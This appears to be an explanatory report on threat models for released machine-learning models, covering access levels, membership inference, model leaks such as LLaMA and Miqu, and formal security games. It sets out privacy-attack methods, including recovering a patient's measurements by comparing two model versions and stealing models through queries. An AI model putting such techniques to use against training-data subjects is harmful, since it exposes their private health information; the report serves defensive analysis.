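# Threat Models for Released Machine-Learning Models: Who Counts as an Adversary and What Their Access Allows

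## Released models, the parties involved, and what a threat model states

In computer security, a threat model states who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Engineers write one before they claim that a system is secure, because a system that is secure against a curious customer may not be secure against a thief with a full copy. The organisation that trains a machine-learning model, its publisher, often gives others access to it. Some may only send it questions, while others receive a complete copy. The threat model must state which of these people count as possible adversaries, and what their access allows them to do to the people in the training data, the publisher, other users and the public.

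### Parameters, and why a copy is enough

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The form of the function is called the architecture. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) writes the function as h_θ(x), where x is the input and θ is the list of parameters.

Take a hospital that wants to know which of its tuberculosis patients carry a drug-resistant strain. It trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, on the records of patients it has treated for tuberculosis, and it means to share the result with partner clinics. A toy version could work from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, with three parameters, w₁, w₂ and b:

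p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Here p is the probability that the strain is resistant. Computing p from a patient's measurements is a forward pass. With w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −0.3 and b = −0.2, measurements of 2 and 1 give p = 0.62.

Training sets the parameters. Suppose this patient did carry the resistant strain, so the right answer was 1. The loss, which measures how wrong the model was, is then −ln p. Its gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter: (p − 1)x₁ for w₁, (p − 1)x₂ for w₂ and p − 1 for b. If the hospital moves each parameter against its slope by a tenth of the slope's size, p for the same patient rises from 0.62 to 0.67. Training repeats such steps over all the records until the loss is small enough. Fine-tuning continues training from the finished parameters on new data, and a partner clinic could do it with its own patients' records.

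The step also makes the model more confident about that patient than it was before. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (2023) explains that models tend to behave differently on inputs from their training data, and that attackers use this difference to decide whether a given record was in that data. This attack is called membership inference.

Once training ends, θ stays fixed, and a forward pass needs the architecture, the parameters and an input. Anyone with a copy of the model and suitable hardware can run it, compute gradients with respect to the parameters or the input, and fine-tune it, all without the publisher's involvement or knowledge. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts computing infrastructure among the practical conditions of access. Hardware is a real obstacle for a private person who wants to run the largest language models, but a laptop would probably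 be enough for the hospital's classifier.

### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways of giving access to a model in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence written partly for policymakers, has a similar table with seven levels. A security analyst cares less about openness than about what the client (any party with access to the model) ends up holding. The analyst therefore needs separate rows for a model shipped inside an app and for a download that requires approval, which the report's table lacks.

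| Form of release | What the client gets | What the publisher can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query service | Answers to the inputs it sends | Log, filter or refuse queries; change or withdraw the model | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning service | Answers, and use of a version trained further on the client's data | The same, and inspect the client's training data | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
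| Model inside an app or device | The parameters, in a form meant to be hard to read | Send updates, which the client may block | Compressed models on smartphones |
| Gated download | The parameter files, after approval or acceptance of a licence | Turn applicants away; pursue breaches of the licence | A Stanford model of health records |
| Open download | The parameter files, without approval | Publish a new version and hope that people adopt it | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |

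The biggest change in the table comes after the second row. In the first two rows, every computation runs on machines the publisher owns or rents, and a correction reaches everyone at once. From the third row on, the client has the parameters, even where the publisher has tried to hide them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *SoK* that companies compress models and put them on smartphones, where reverse engineering may recover the internals.

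Gating a model limits who can get its files but does not control what they do with them afterwards. Stanford researchers trained a model on the coded records of roughly 2.5 million patients and gated it because those records are sensitive. Hugging Face, the platform that hosts the files, requires applicants to accept a health-data licence, prove they have completed a course on research with human data, and promise not to run experiments that harm human subjects. Applicants who meet these conditions get a copy of the model, just as they would with an open model, and only the law and their own conscience then hold them to the promise.

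This kind of release also cannot be undone. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, but no one can recall copies that people have already stored or uploaded elsewhere. Most open downloads do not include the training data or training code, so they are usually called "open-weight" rather than "open source". The hospital, too, would send its clinics the classifier and keep the patient records.

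### The parties and what each may lose

The publisher is whoever trains or adapts a model and gives others access to it. The publisher may lose the model's value. De Cristofaro put the price of a typical image-classification service in 2020 at about $1 to $10 per thousand queries, and a client who manages to copy the model can stop paying. A model that catches spam or fraud is useful partly because it is secret, since someone who has learned how it classifies inputs can often evade it. A hospital may have little to sell, but it owes its patients confidentiality and is accountable for leaks.

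The hosting platform stores and distributes the files. It risks its reputation, and possibly legal trouble, over what it distributes, and its terms of service can exclude models modified for harmful purposes.

Clients also face risks, although threat models for released models mostly treat them as the threat. A clinic that uses a query service sends its patients' data to the publisher with every query. If it becomes a recipient, a client who holds a copy of the parameters, it can keep that data on its own machines, but it inherits any flaws in the model and must install corrections itself. A clinic that fine-tunes its copy and passes the result on also becomes a publisher.

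End users are the people who use the client's product or whose treatment depends on its output, here the patients and doctors at the clinic. They suffer when the model gives a wrong answer, including one that somebody caused on purpose.

The people in the training data usually have no dealings with the client, but they may lose privacy through membership inference. In *SoK*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) describe a model trained on the records of patients with an infectious disease, where anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns that the person was infected. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* has a similar example, in which an attacker infers from a person's membership in the training data of a hospital's cancer model that the person has or had cancer. That inference holds only if all the training records came from cancer patients, and a model that predicts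 who has cancer normally needs records from healthy people too. Membership in the tuberculosis classifier's training data would reveal illness, because the classifier separates resistant from ordinary strains and everyone in its data was ill. Even when membership doesn't reveal a diagnosis, it can reveal where someone received care, as *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes.

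Finally, the public bears the harm when people use a model maliciously. This matters little for a tuberculosis classifier but a good deal for a general-purpose language model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a language model's safeguards (the training and filtering meant to stop it from giving harmful help) are much easier to remove once its weights are open.

### The four parts of a threat model

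Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They insist on one because a claim about a defence is scientific only if some experiment could contradict it, and without a threat model nobody can say which experiment would count. An attacker with no limits would defeat every defence, so a successful attack would show nothing about the particular defence being tested.

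*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes an attacker's knowledge (what they have access to) from their capability (what they can alter). The distinction is somewhat less clear for a released model, because a recipient who can read the parameters can also alter them, though only in their own copy.

Goals, knowledge and capabilities describe an adversary the analyst has already chosen. For a released model, who counts as an adversary is disputed, so the threat model should state that choice as a fourth part. A complete entry for the hospital might read as follows.

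The adversary is a partner clinic that has received the classifier, an employee of the clinic acting alone, or someone who has broken into the clinic's computers. The goal is to find out whether a man who has applied for a job at the clinic was ever treated for tuberculosis at the hospital. The adversary knows the classifier's architecture and all its parameters, in general terms how the hospital trained it, and the man's measurements from the time of his supposed treatment, but does not have the training records. The adversary can run the classifier on any input as often as it likes, compute gradients, and change its own copy. It cannot change the hospital's records, the training, or the copies at other clinics.

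One item on that list, the man's measurements, is a lot to require of an attacker. Membership inference starts from a record the attacker already has and confirms that it was in the training set. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* therefore treats it as a different risk from direct exposure of patient data, and as far more worrying if it works with little information about the person. The hospital should also discount whatever the clinic could have guessed without the model. If most people with such measurements have had tuberculosis, a correct guess shows very little about the classifier.

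Changing one entry in the threat model gives a different problem, and a defence that works against one adversary may be useless against another. If the hospital keeps the classifier on its own server and answers queries, the adversary's goal stays the same, but the adversary sees only inputs and outputs. If the clinic wants to sell the classifier under its own name, the hospital is the target, and a clinic that already holds a copy needs no further technical work. If the clinic studies its copy to find inputs that fool identical copies at other clinics, those clinics' patients are at risk.

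### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Analysts usually describe an adversary's knowledge of the model itself with one of three terms. Black-box access means the adversary can send inputs and see outputs. The publisher may restrict this further by capping the number of queries or returning only the most likely answer. White-box access means the adversary has the architecture and parameters, and so can run any computation on them. Grey-box access is anything in between. For example, the adversary may see output probabilities, know which public model the publisher started from, or be able to use a fine-tuning service.

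This is close to the usage of Salem and colleagues, who also define the terms mathematically, though they would still call a service that returns probabilities black-box. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for one who has the parameters but not the training data. Papernot and colleagues, and later De Cristofaro, apply "white-box" to an attacker with some information about the model or its training data. The partner clinic with its downloaded classifier is therefore a white-box adversary to some authors and a gray-box one to NIST. For released models, the most useful boundary is access to the parameters, since a release provides them and hardly any recipient would qualify as white-box under NIST's definition.

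A client's level of access can also rise without the publisher's consent. Salem and colleagues observe that a client who steals a model through its query interface moves from black-box to white-box access. Stealing the model's files also gives white-box access, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

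In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Armies lose equipment and staff take bribes, and an army whose whole system is exposed has to design and distribute a new one. If only the key is exposed, the army can change it quickly because it is short. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system", meaning that a designer should assume the opponent will immediately learn everything about the design and should rely only on the key for secrecy.

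Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and argue that nobody can reasonably expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) states that a threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. Neither claim covers the parameters, so a publisher who runs a query service might hope to rely on keeping them secret, as a cipher relies on its key.

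A model's parameters make a poor secret. According to Carlini and colleagues, a legitimate secret must be easy for the defender to replace after a leak, and an adversary must be unable to extract anything about it through queries. Replacing parameters requires another training run, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading general-purpose models, and queries do reveal information about them. Even so, a publisher that keeps its parameters on a server has information that the client lacks.

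A publisher that releases them has given that up too. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) ties the white-box assumption to Kerckhoffs's principle, but the principle is hardly needed for a released model, because the publisher itself has sent the parameters to the client. The hospital's patient records remain secret, but they are what it wants to protect, not a means of protection. Fresh randomness doesn't help much either. Carlini and colleagues accept random numbers drawn anew for each query as a proper secret, and they could be one on the hospital's own server. On the clinic's computer, however, the clinic draws the numbers and can fix them or switch them off. Most released models therefore have nothing that serves as the key. The exceptions require special design, such as random noise that the publisher adds during training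 and never discloses, or a cryptographic key locked inside the client's hardware.

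## Why every recipient is treated as a possible adversary

A threat model can name a partner clinic as the adversary without assuming that the clinic has bad intentions. A hospital that has given clinics its model's parameters can no longer rely on keeping them secret, but it might still trust the clinics. It has worked with them for years and has no reason to think that any of them wants to find out who has had tuberculosis, so naming them as adversaries can seem insulting, or at least wasteful.

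### The argument from the worst holder

Nobody can recall a copy, so the hospital has to trust each clinic, including its future managers, for as long as the files exist. Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023) point out in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* that attacks may also grow stronger over time.

The hospital also cannot check what a clinic intends. One clinic might run the classifier on a new patient, while another runs it on a job applicant to see whether he was in the training data. The computation may be exactly the same in both cases, and it happens on the clinics' own machines, so the hospital has no logs to search for odd patterns.

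Anyone who can run the model can also copy its files and pass them to someone who has promised the hospital nothing. The classifier will eventually reach people beyond the hospital's list of partners, and nobody can say in advance who they will be.

Suppose the hospital promises each patient that nobody can use the classifier to learn much about them. Call a holder's advantage how much more successfully it learns about a patient with the model than it could without it. The hospital keeps its promise only if even the largest advantage among the holders is small. If 999 clinics never try to learn about patients, their advantages are zero, but the thousandth clinic can still break the promise by using the model to learn about one patient. The hospital doesn't know who the holders will be or what they will try, so it can keep the promise only by limiting what any computation on the parameters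 could reveal.

This reasoning works because the promise covers each patient separately and a disclosure can't be undone. It is less complete for harms that add up across recipients. A thousand people using a language model for fraud do more damage than one, so a publisher worried about the public should consider how many recipients might misuse the model, as well as how much harm the worst of them could do. It should also consider the release's marginal risk, which is the harm those people could do with the model beyond what they could already do without it.

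"Adversary" names a role in the analysis. In *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*, Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017) quote the computer scientist Willis Ware's rule that the design of a privacy system cannot make use of its users' good will. A bank that requires two signatures on large payments follows the same rule without accusing its clerks of anything. The adversary can even be someone helping the publisher. Cretu and colleagues describe one adversary who already knows some of the training records, and say this reflects what an auditor can do. If a hospital hires someone to attack its classifier before release, that person is the adversary in that test.

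### How researchers state the assumption

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) presents a way of adding noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any one record. An attack known at the time had recovered face images from a facial-recognition model with only black-box access, but Abadi and colleagues designed their method for an adversary who knows the whole training procedure and has the parameters. Their main reason was that companies had begun to run models on phones and tablets. This spares users from sending their data to a server, but the publisher must then assume that the parameters may face "hostile inspection".

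Their adversary may also control some or all of the training records other than the one under attack. They justify this with crowdsourced data, where a publisher cannot always rule out such control. In the hospital's case, an adversary with full control would have made up every patient's record but one. That is hard to imagine, but a guarantee that holds against such a person also holds against a nurse who knows half the patients on the ward.

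The 2017 paper, which has several of the same authors, gives two reasons for preferring the white-box threat model. The first is that anyone who can inspect a model's internals can also run it on inputs of their choice, so a defence that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones. The second is that the white-box definition is simpler, because a black-box one must also state the restrictions on the attacker, such as the number of queries. The authors accept that black-box threats may be the most common, but they do not consider white-box threats unrealistic, particularly when the attacker controls the device.

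Two of the secure-design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder distilled in the 1970s show what a publisher gains by assuming the worst. One requires every access to sensitive data to pass through the protection mechanism. If a model resists white-box attacks, its internals are not sensitive, so the hospital can concentrate on guarding the patient records instead. The other principle asks the designer to compare the resources an attacker has with those needed to get past the protection. A hospital that relied on a cap of, say, 500 queries would have to work out how much an attacker could learn from them, and whether three clinics might pool their allowances. If its defence already allows for unlimited computation on the parameters, the hospital needs neither estimate.

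The choice of adversary also changes what the publisher builds. The hospital could train a hundred classifiers on separate groups of patients and let them vote on each new case. No single patient could sway many votes, so the vote should protect patients against a client who sees only its result. But each classifier still carries traces of its own patients, and a recipient of all hundred could examine each one. Abadi and colleagues describe a remedy in which the classifiers label unrelated, non-private examples by a noisy vote, a new "student" model is trained on those labels, and only the student is released.

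*An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Hyland and Tople, 2019) gives an example very similar to the tuberculosis classifier. A hospital trains a disease-detection model on its patients' records and uploads it to a cloud provider for other hospitals to use. Hyland and Tople count anyone with access to the parameters as an adversary, including a cloud provider that only stores the files. They also assume that the adversary knows training details such as the learning rate and the number of iterations.

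Hyland and Tople assume that the hospital keeps only the random seed secret. A computer uses this number to generate the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the records. The seed comes close to being a secret key, which most released models lack. Hyland and Tople examined whether the randomness already present in training hides individual patients. They found that it added some privacy for simple models on some datasets, but very little for neural networks.

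### Curious, malicious, compromised, careless and colluding recipients

A recipient doesn't have to be hostile to harm the hospital's patients. A curious clinic doesn't share the files but runs whatever it likes on them, so a bored analyst might test whether a neighbour was in the training data. A malicious clinic asked for the classifier to attack it, or turned hostile later. A compromised clinic is honest, but an intruder has taken its copy. A careless clinic leaves the files in a public folder or sells an old laptop without wiping it.

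These differences hardly matter to a patient, because anyone who has the files can learn the same information from them, but they matter to a hospital deciding what to do about the risk. Better security at the clinic helps against intruders but not against the analyst, who is supposed to have access. Training staff in data protection may prevent carelessness, but it won't stop a clinic that intends to misuse the files.

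If colluding clinics all have the same classifier, they learn nothing new about its parameters by sharing it, though they can pool their patient data and computing power. If they have different versions, they can compare them. For example, one clinic might have the toy classifier from before its single training step on a patient with measurements 2 and 1, and another might have the version from after it. By subtracting the earlier parameters from the later ones, they find that w₁ rose by about 0.076, and w₂ and b by about 0.038 each. In this kind of model, each weight changes by the change in b multiplied by the corresponding measurement, so dividing the weight changes by 0.038 gives the patient's exact measurements, 2 and 1. The rise in b also shows that the strain was resistant.

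A real update mixes many records over many steps, so an adversary could rarely separate their effects cleanly. Still, a hospital that retrains its classifier every month and sends out each new version should plan for one adversary who holds every version.

### The chance that at least one copy leaks

Let p now stand for the probability that a given recipient's copy gets out, through malice, theft or carelessness, and let n be the number of recipients. If each copy leaks or stays put independently of the others, the chance that all of them stay put is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one leak is

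1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking, which would be a good record for any organisation, the chance of a leak is 1% with ten recipients and about 10% with a hundred. With a thousand, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep it down to 5% with a thousand recipients, the publisher would need each recipient's chance of leaking to be only about 1 in 20,000.

The risk of a leak grows over time. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of a leak per year, a thousand recipients have a 99% chance of at least one leak over five years.

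The formula assumes that leaks are independent, and they may not be. Suppose all thousand clinics store the classifier with the same file-sharing company, and the only danger is a 0.1% chance that someone breaks into it. Each clinic's risk is still 0.1%, but so is the chance of any leak, because a break-in would expose every copy. Suppose instead that exactly one of the thousand applicants is an impostor who will publish the files, and the hospital cannot tell which. Each applicant again has a 0.1% chance of being the one who leaks, but a leak is certain. A 0.1% risk for each recipient can therefore mean an overall risk anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

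A model that many people want probably resembles the second case more than the first. Impostors have a reason to apply for it, and more will apply as it becomes more famous. A classifier for drug-resistant tuberculosis is unlikely to attract many impostors.

### Two gated models that leaked

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. The company chose a non-commercial research licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse" and decided case by case whether to give access to applicants from universities, industry laboratories, government and civil society (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a torrent link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download LLaMA, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People who download files through a torrent also share pieces of them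 with others, so there is no central server to shut down.

Meta did not deny the leak and told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). This statement does not establish whether the source was an approved researcher, someone who had tricked Meta into approving them, or someone who had taken a researcher's copy. The argument from the worst holder applies in all three cases.

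Meta (2023) then sent GitHub a copyright notice, dated 20 March, asking it to remove a repository that helped people download LLaMA. Meta claimed that most of the copies other users had made of that repository also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. By then the torrent had been circulating for more than two weeks. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them (US Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread widely because it had so little protection.

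The second leak came from a much smaller group of recipients. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. The model did so well on common tests that people began to guess who had made it. On 31 January, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old Mistral model (post reproduced in TechBriefly, 2024). Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to make the model for "a few selected customers".

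The leaked copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning that its parameters had been rounded so that it would run on weaker hardware. Neither the watermark nor the quantisation prevented the leak, and VentureBeat quotes a machine-learning scientist who was already recommending an unquantised version made by another user. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not ask for the files to be taken down.

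We can't estimate p from two leaks, because leaks make the news and gated models that don't leak usually go unreported. With ten customers and a p of 0.1%, a leak from one of Mistral's customers would have been very unlikely. This suggests that the risk per customer was higher, but a single case is weak evidence. The Mistral leak is better evidence about who leaks. Mistral had chosen to work with the customer, the person responsible was one of the customer's employees, and Mensch attributed the leak to enthusiasm, so vetting the customer would probably not have revealed the risk.

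### What vetting, contracts and licences change

Vetting reduces both p and n. An application form deters people unwilling to give their names, and a careful check may exclude an organisation with bad security. But the publisher learns only about the applicant at the time of the application, and very little about who will have access to the files three years later.

A contract or licence deters people who expect to be caught. If the tuberculosis classifier appeared on a public website, the hospital could find it and might be able to use a fingerprint, a hidden mark that differs from copy to copy, to identify which clinic to sue. But if a clinic employee uses the classifier to test whether a job applicant was once a patient, the hospital will most likely never know. Contracts therefore discourage publishing the files much more than they discourage quiet misuse, which is what the patient in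 this example has to fear.

They also create liability, which gives the publisher a claim for damages and the clinic a reason to spend money on security. The patient may get some compensation, but the employer still knows what was disclosed. A contract also binds only those who sign it, and someone who downloads LLaMA from a torrent has made no agreement with Meta. This is presumably why Meta relied on copyright when it wrote to GitHub.

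Legal action can often achieve delay, and the value of that delay depends on what the publisher wants to protect. Mensch could joke about attribution because Mistral had better models by then. A company whose newest model leaks has more to lose, and each month that takedowns keep competitors from using it is worth money. Delay is less useful for protecting a medical history, which stays sensitive for a lifetime while attacks on old copies of the classifier improve.

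Gating can also do some harm once a model has leaked. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. Researchers who respected the licence still had to wait for Meta's approval, which fraudsters could avoid by using the leaked copy.

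The senators also asked whether Meta had considered offering the model through an interface or letting researchers run it in a restricted environment on Meta's own systems. With either option, researchers would have had no copy to pass on, but they would also have had less freedom to study the model. The senators acknowledged in their letter that full access permits research that is harder to do with closed systems.

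### The objection that this attacker is too strong

Assuming that any recipient may be an adversary has a drawback, because the noise added during training to protect patients also tends to make the model less accurate. If the hospital's classifier misses more resistant strains as a result, other patients are harmed by a defence against an adversary who may not exist.

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that a membership inference attack is a real threat only if it meets five conditions at once. The attack must be reliable, affordable, and able to disclose something sensitive about an identifiable person. The target model must be good enough that somebody would deploy it, and it must not be badly overfitted, which they define as being over 10 percentage points more accurate on its training data than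 on new data. They reviewed 13 well-known attacks, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and no attack met all five conditions.

Their reliability condition takes up the point that a correct guess may owe little to the model. Let m be the share of the candidates who really were in the training data, TPR the share of members whom the attack flags, and FPR the share of non-members whom it flags by mistake. The share of flagged people who really are members is then

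precision = m × TPR / (m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR)

One of the attacks flagged 7.3% of members and 0.1% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, as most experiments assume, its precision is almost 99%. If only a tenth are, precision falls to 89%, below the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require. Only 16 of the 61 combinations passed this test.

They also describe a "membership paradox". If the training data cover a whole population, everybody already knows who is in the data. If the data cover only part of the population, a person whom the attack flags can reply that the record belongs to somebody else with the same characteristics. They leave white-box attacks out of the review, saying that these are often unfeasible in the real world, where attackers usually have only black-box access.

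That last claim is true of many query services, but it cannot apply to recipients, because the publisher sends them the parameters. The review also covers only classifiers. Jebreel and colleagues leave generative models, such as language models, to future work, and note that these models have been shown to memorise and leak training data.

Their test of whether an attack is too expensive is also rather strict for small models. They rate an attack as expensive if it requires two or more extra models, however little computation those models take to train. One attack on a classifier of handwritten digits passed their tests of overfitting, quality and reliability, but failed this one because it needed fifty extra models. An ordinary computer could probably train fifty digit classifiers overnight, and the tuberculosis classifier is not much bigger. However, that attack identified only one true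 member, so it is weak evidence that patients are in great danger.

The demand for near-certainty is harder to accept. Jebreel and colleagues concede that less certain inferences can provide leads for further investigation, and the clinic's manager, deciding whether to hire someone, may reject him on a strong suspicion alone. The applicant will probably never get the chance to reply that the record might be someone else's.

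Their objection is stronger against the other powers that researchers give the adversary. Every recipient has the parameters, but a recipient doesn't necessarily know or control nearly all the training records. Cretu and colleagues, who study white-box attacks, prefer to assume an adversary who does not know which records the publisher used, because they find this more realistic for models on people's devices. The hospital could reasonably make the same assumption when it tests its classifier, and if the tests find very little leakage, it has a reason to add less noise.

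The law may allow this too. Jebreel and colleagues cite the EU's data protection regulation, which judges the risk of disclosure by the means "reasonably likely" to be used, taking account of cost, time and available technology. If the hospital runs a query service, it can reassess that risk every year and change the service if necessary, but if it releases a classifier, it has to judge now what will be reasonably likely for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

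## From queries to parameters: the levels of access defined and compared

A hospital that keeps its tuberculosis classifier on a server and answers queries exposes less than one that sends out copies. An analyst needs a single measure that fits both arrangements to work out how much less. Salem and colleagues take theirs from cryptography, where researchers define security through games. A game is a random experiment in which an adversary tries to guess something that a challenger knows, and the challenger stands in for the publisher.

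### Access as a move in a game

For membership inference, the game runs as follows.

1. The challenger draws n records at random from a population to form the training set.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads it picks a record z from the training set, and on tails it draws z afresh from the population.
3. The challenger trains a model on the training set and obtains the parameters θ.
4. The adversary receives z and some form of access to the model, and guesses how the coin fell.

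The adversary also knows the population, the training algorithm and n. A change in the level of access affects only step 4. Write θ(x) for the model's output on input x. Under black-box access, the adversary may consult an oracle, a procedure that takes an input and returns an answer without showing how it got there:

O^θ(x): return θ(x)

A publisher that caps the number of queries and hides the probabilities offers a weaker oracle, with a counter q that starts at zero:

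O_N^θ(x): add 1 to q; if q ≤ N, return the most likely label; otherwise return nothing

Under white-box access, the challenger gives the adversary the model's parameters, so the adversary needs no oracle. Salem and colleagues write this as A(θ, …). For the toy classifier and a patient with measurements 2 and 1, the first oracle returns 0.62 and the capped oracle returns "resistant". A recipient of the model file can compute either answer from the parameters 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2.

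Salem and colleagues score the adversary by its advantage. If G is the share of games it would win from prior knowledge alone, without any access to the model, then

Adv(A) = (Pr[A guesses correctly] − G) / (1 − G)

An advantage of 0 means that the model was no help, and an advantage of 1 means that the adversary is never wrong. With a fair coin, G is 0.5, so a clinic that guesses correctly in 60% of games has an advantage of 0.2, a fifth of the way from guessing to certainty. A clinic that is right 92% of the time also has an advantage of 0.2 if it could have been right 90% of the time without the model.

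Because the challenger picks z at random, this advantage is an average over patients. The hospital made its promise to each patient separately, and Salem and colleagues warn that the risk for unusual records can be much higher than the average. To measure the worst case, they describe a version in which the adversary chooses the record.

### Why a copy is worth at least as much as queries

A recipient can use their own copy of the model to run any attack that needs only queries. Whenever the attack calls for θ(x), the recipient does a forward pass and supplies the result. If the real server returns only labels, the recipient keeps the most likely label and discards the probabilities. If the server stops after N queries, the recipient also stops after N. The attack receives exactly the answers the server would have given, so it guesses correctly just as often.

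Every query attack therefore has a white-box counterpart with the same advantage. By the same reasoning, a client with the full oracle can imitate the capped one. If each term stands for the best possible attack at that level of access, then

Adv(parameters) ≥ Adv(unlimited queries) ≥ Adv(N labels)

The inequality compares the best attacks, so a poorly designed white-box attack may still do worse than a well-designed query attack. It also assumes that the recipient can afford to run the forward passes. With a very large language model, paying for a query service might be cheaper than running the copy.

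The argument still holds if the server adds random noise to each probability, because the recipient can add noise of the same kind or leave it out and see the clean value.

The reverse inequality doesn't hold in general. Many classifiers are consistent with the same five hundred labels, and a client who has seen only the labels can't tell which one is on the server.

### What a copy of the model leaves out

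The proof covers only the model, but a publisher's server often runs more than the model. It may filter questions and answers, log queries, and look up documents to add to the input. NIST describes this last practice, retrieval-augmented generation, as a way of connecting language models to corporate databases. A recipient who has only θ can't reproduce answers that depend on those documents.

Suppose the hospital's server looks up a patient's earlier test results before it runs the classifier. A client might trick the server into revealing those results, but a clinic with only the parameters doesn't have them. Likewise, an intruder who wants to know which patients other clinics have asked about needs the logs, not the parameters. An analyst who has bounded what a recipient can learn from θ must still examine the database and the logs separately. Filters are different, because a recipient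 of the parameters doesn't run them.

A recipient's power to alter the model is also limited to its own copy. If a clinic changes b in its copy of the toy classifier from −0.2 to 5, that copy will give the patient with measurements 2 and 1 a 0.997 probability of resistance. The hospital's server and the copies at other clinics will still give 0.62. To harm another clinic's patients by editing, the recipient must persuade that clinic to install the edited version.

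### The computations open to a recipient

White-box access allows "any computation on the parameters", which covers at least seven kinds of work. A fine-tuning service also allows some of them.

| Computation | Query service | Fine-tuning service | Copy of the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on chosen inputs | Up to the publisher's cap, on the publisher's machines | The same | As often as the hardware allows, with no outside log |
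| Compute gradients | Estimates at best | Estimates at best | Exactly |
| Read internal states | No | No | Yes |
| Edit chosen parameters | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tune | No | On data the publisher accepts | On any data, by any method |
| Merge with another model | No | No | Yes, if the architectures match |
| Compress | No | No | Yes |

A gradient with respect to the input shows which small change to the input would change the model's output most. If the inputs are numbers, a client without the parameters can estimate the gradient by changing each number slightly and querying the model again, which takes about one extra query per number. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, point out that this is intractable for language models. These models take text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a token can't be changed by a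 small amount.

Internal states are the numbers that a model computes between input and output. The toy classifier has only one, z, but a large network has many, and they can contain information that does not appear in the output. Merging usually means averaging the parameters of two models that were trained from the same starting point, so that the result has some of the abilities of both. Compression means rounding the parameters, as in the leaked Mistral model, or deleting some of them.

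A recipient can also edit a copy of the model, measure the effect, and start again from the original file, thousands of times if necessary. A client of a fine-tuning service could try something similar, but would pay for each round of training, and the publisher could watch the attempts.

### Grey-box access and the NIST taxonomy

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks, separates an attacker's capabilities from its knowledge. For models that make predictions, such as the hospital's classifier, it lists six capabilities. Five are control over the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use, and the source code, and the ability to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is whether an attacker who tampers with the training data can also choose the labels.

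When classifying attackers by knowledge, NIST places others in the grey area besides the recipient who lacks the training data, such as one who knows the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker may also have data similar to the training data, or know how the publisher turns raw measurements into the model's inputs. Attackers can have any combination of this knowledge, so grey-box access isn't a single level. For example, a clinic with many tuberculosis patients but no access to the parameters knows things that an outsider with a stolen copy of the model doesn't.

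NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that a system offers for normal use. This ranking does not apply to models that anyone can download, because every normal user receives the parameter files.

Knowing the base model can greatly help an adversary. Suppose the hospital had taken a public model for reading chest X-rays and trained only a new final layer. A client could then compute everything up to that layer on its own computer and would have only that layer's parameters left to find. Carlini and colleagues mention an earlier attack that recovers the private final layer of such a model.

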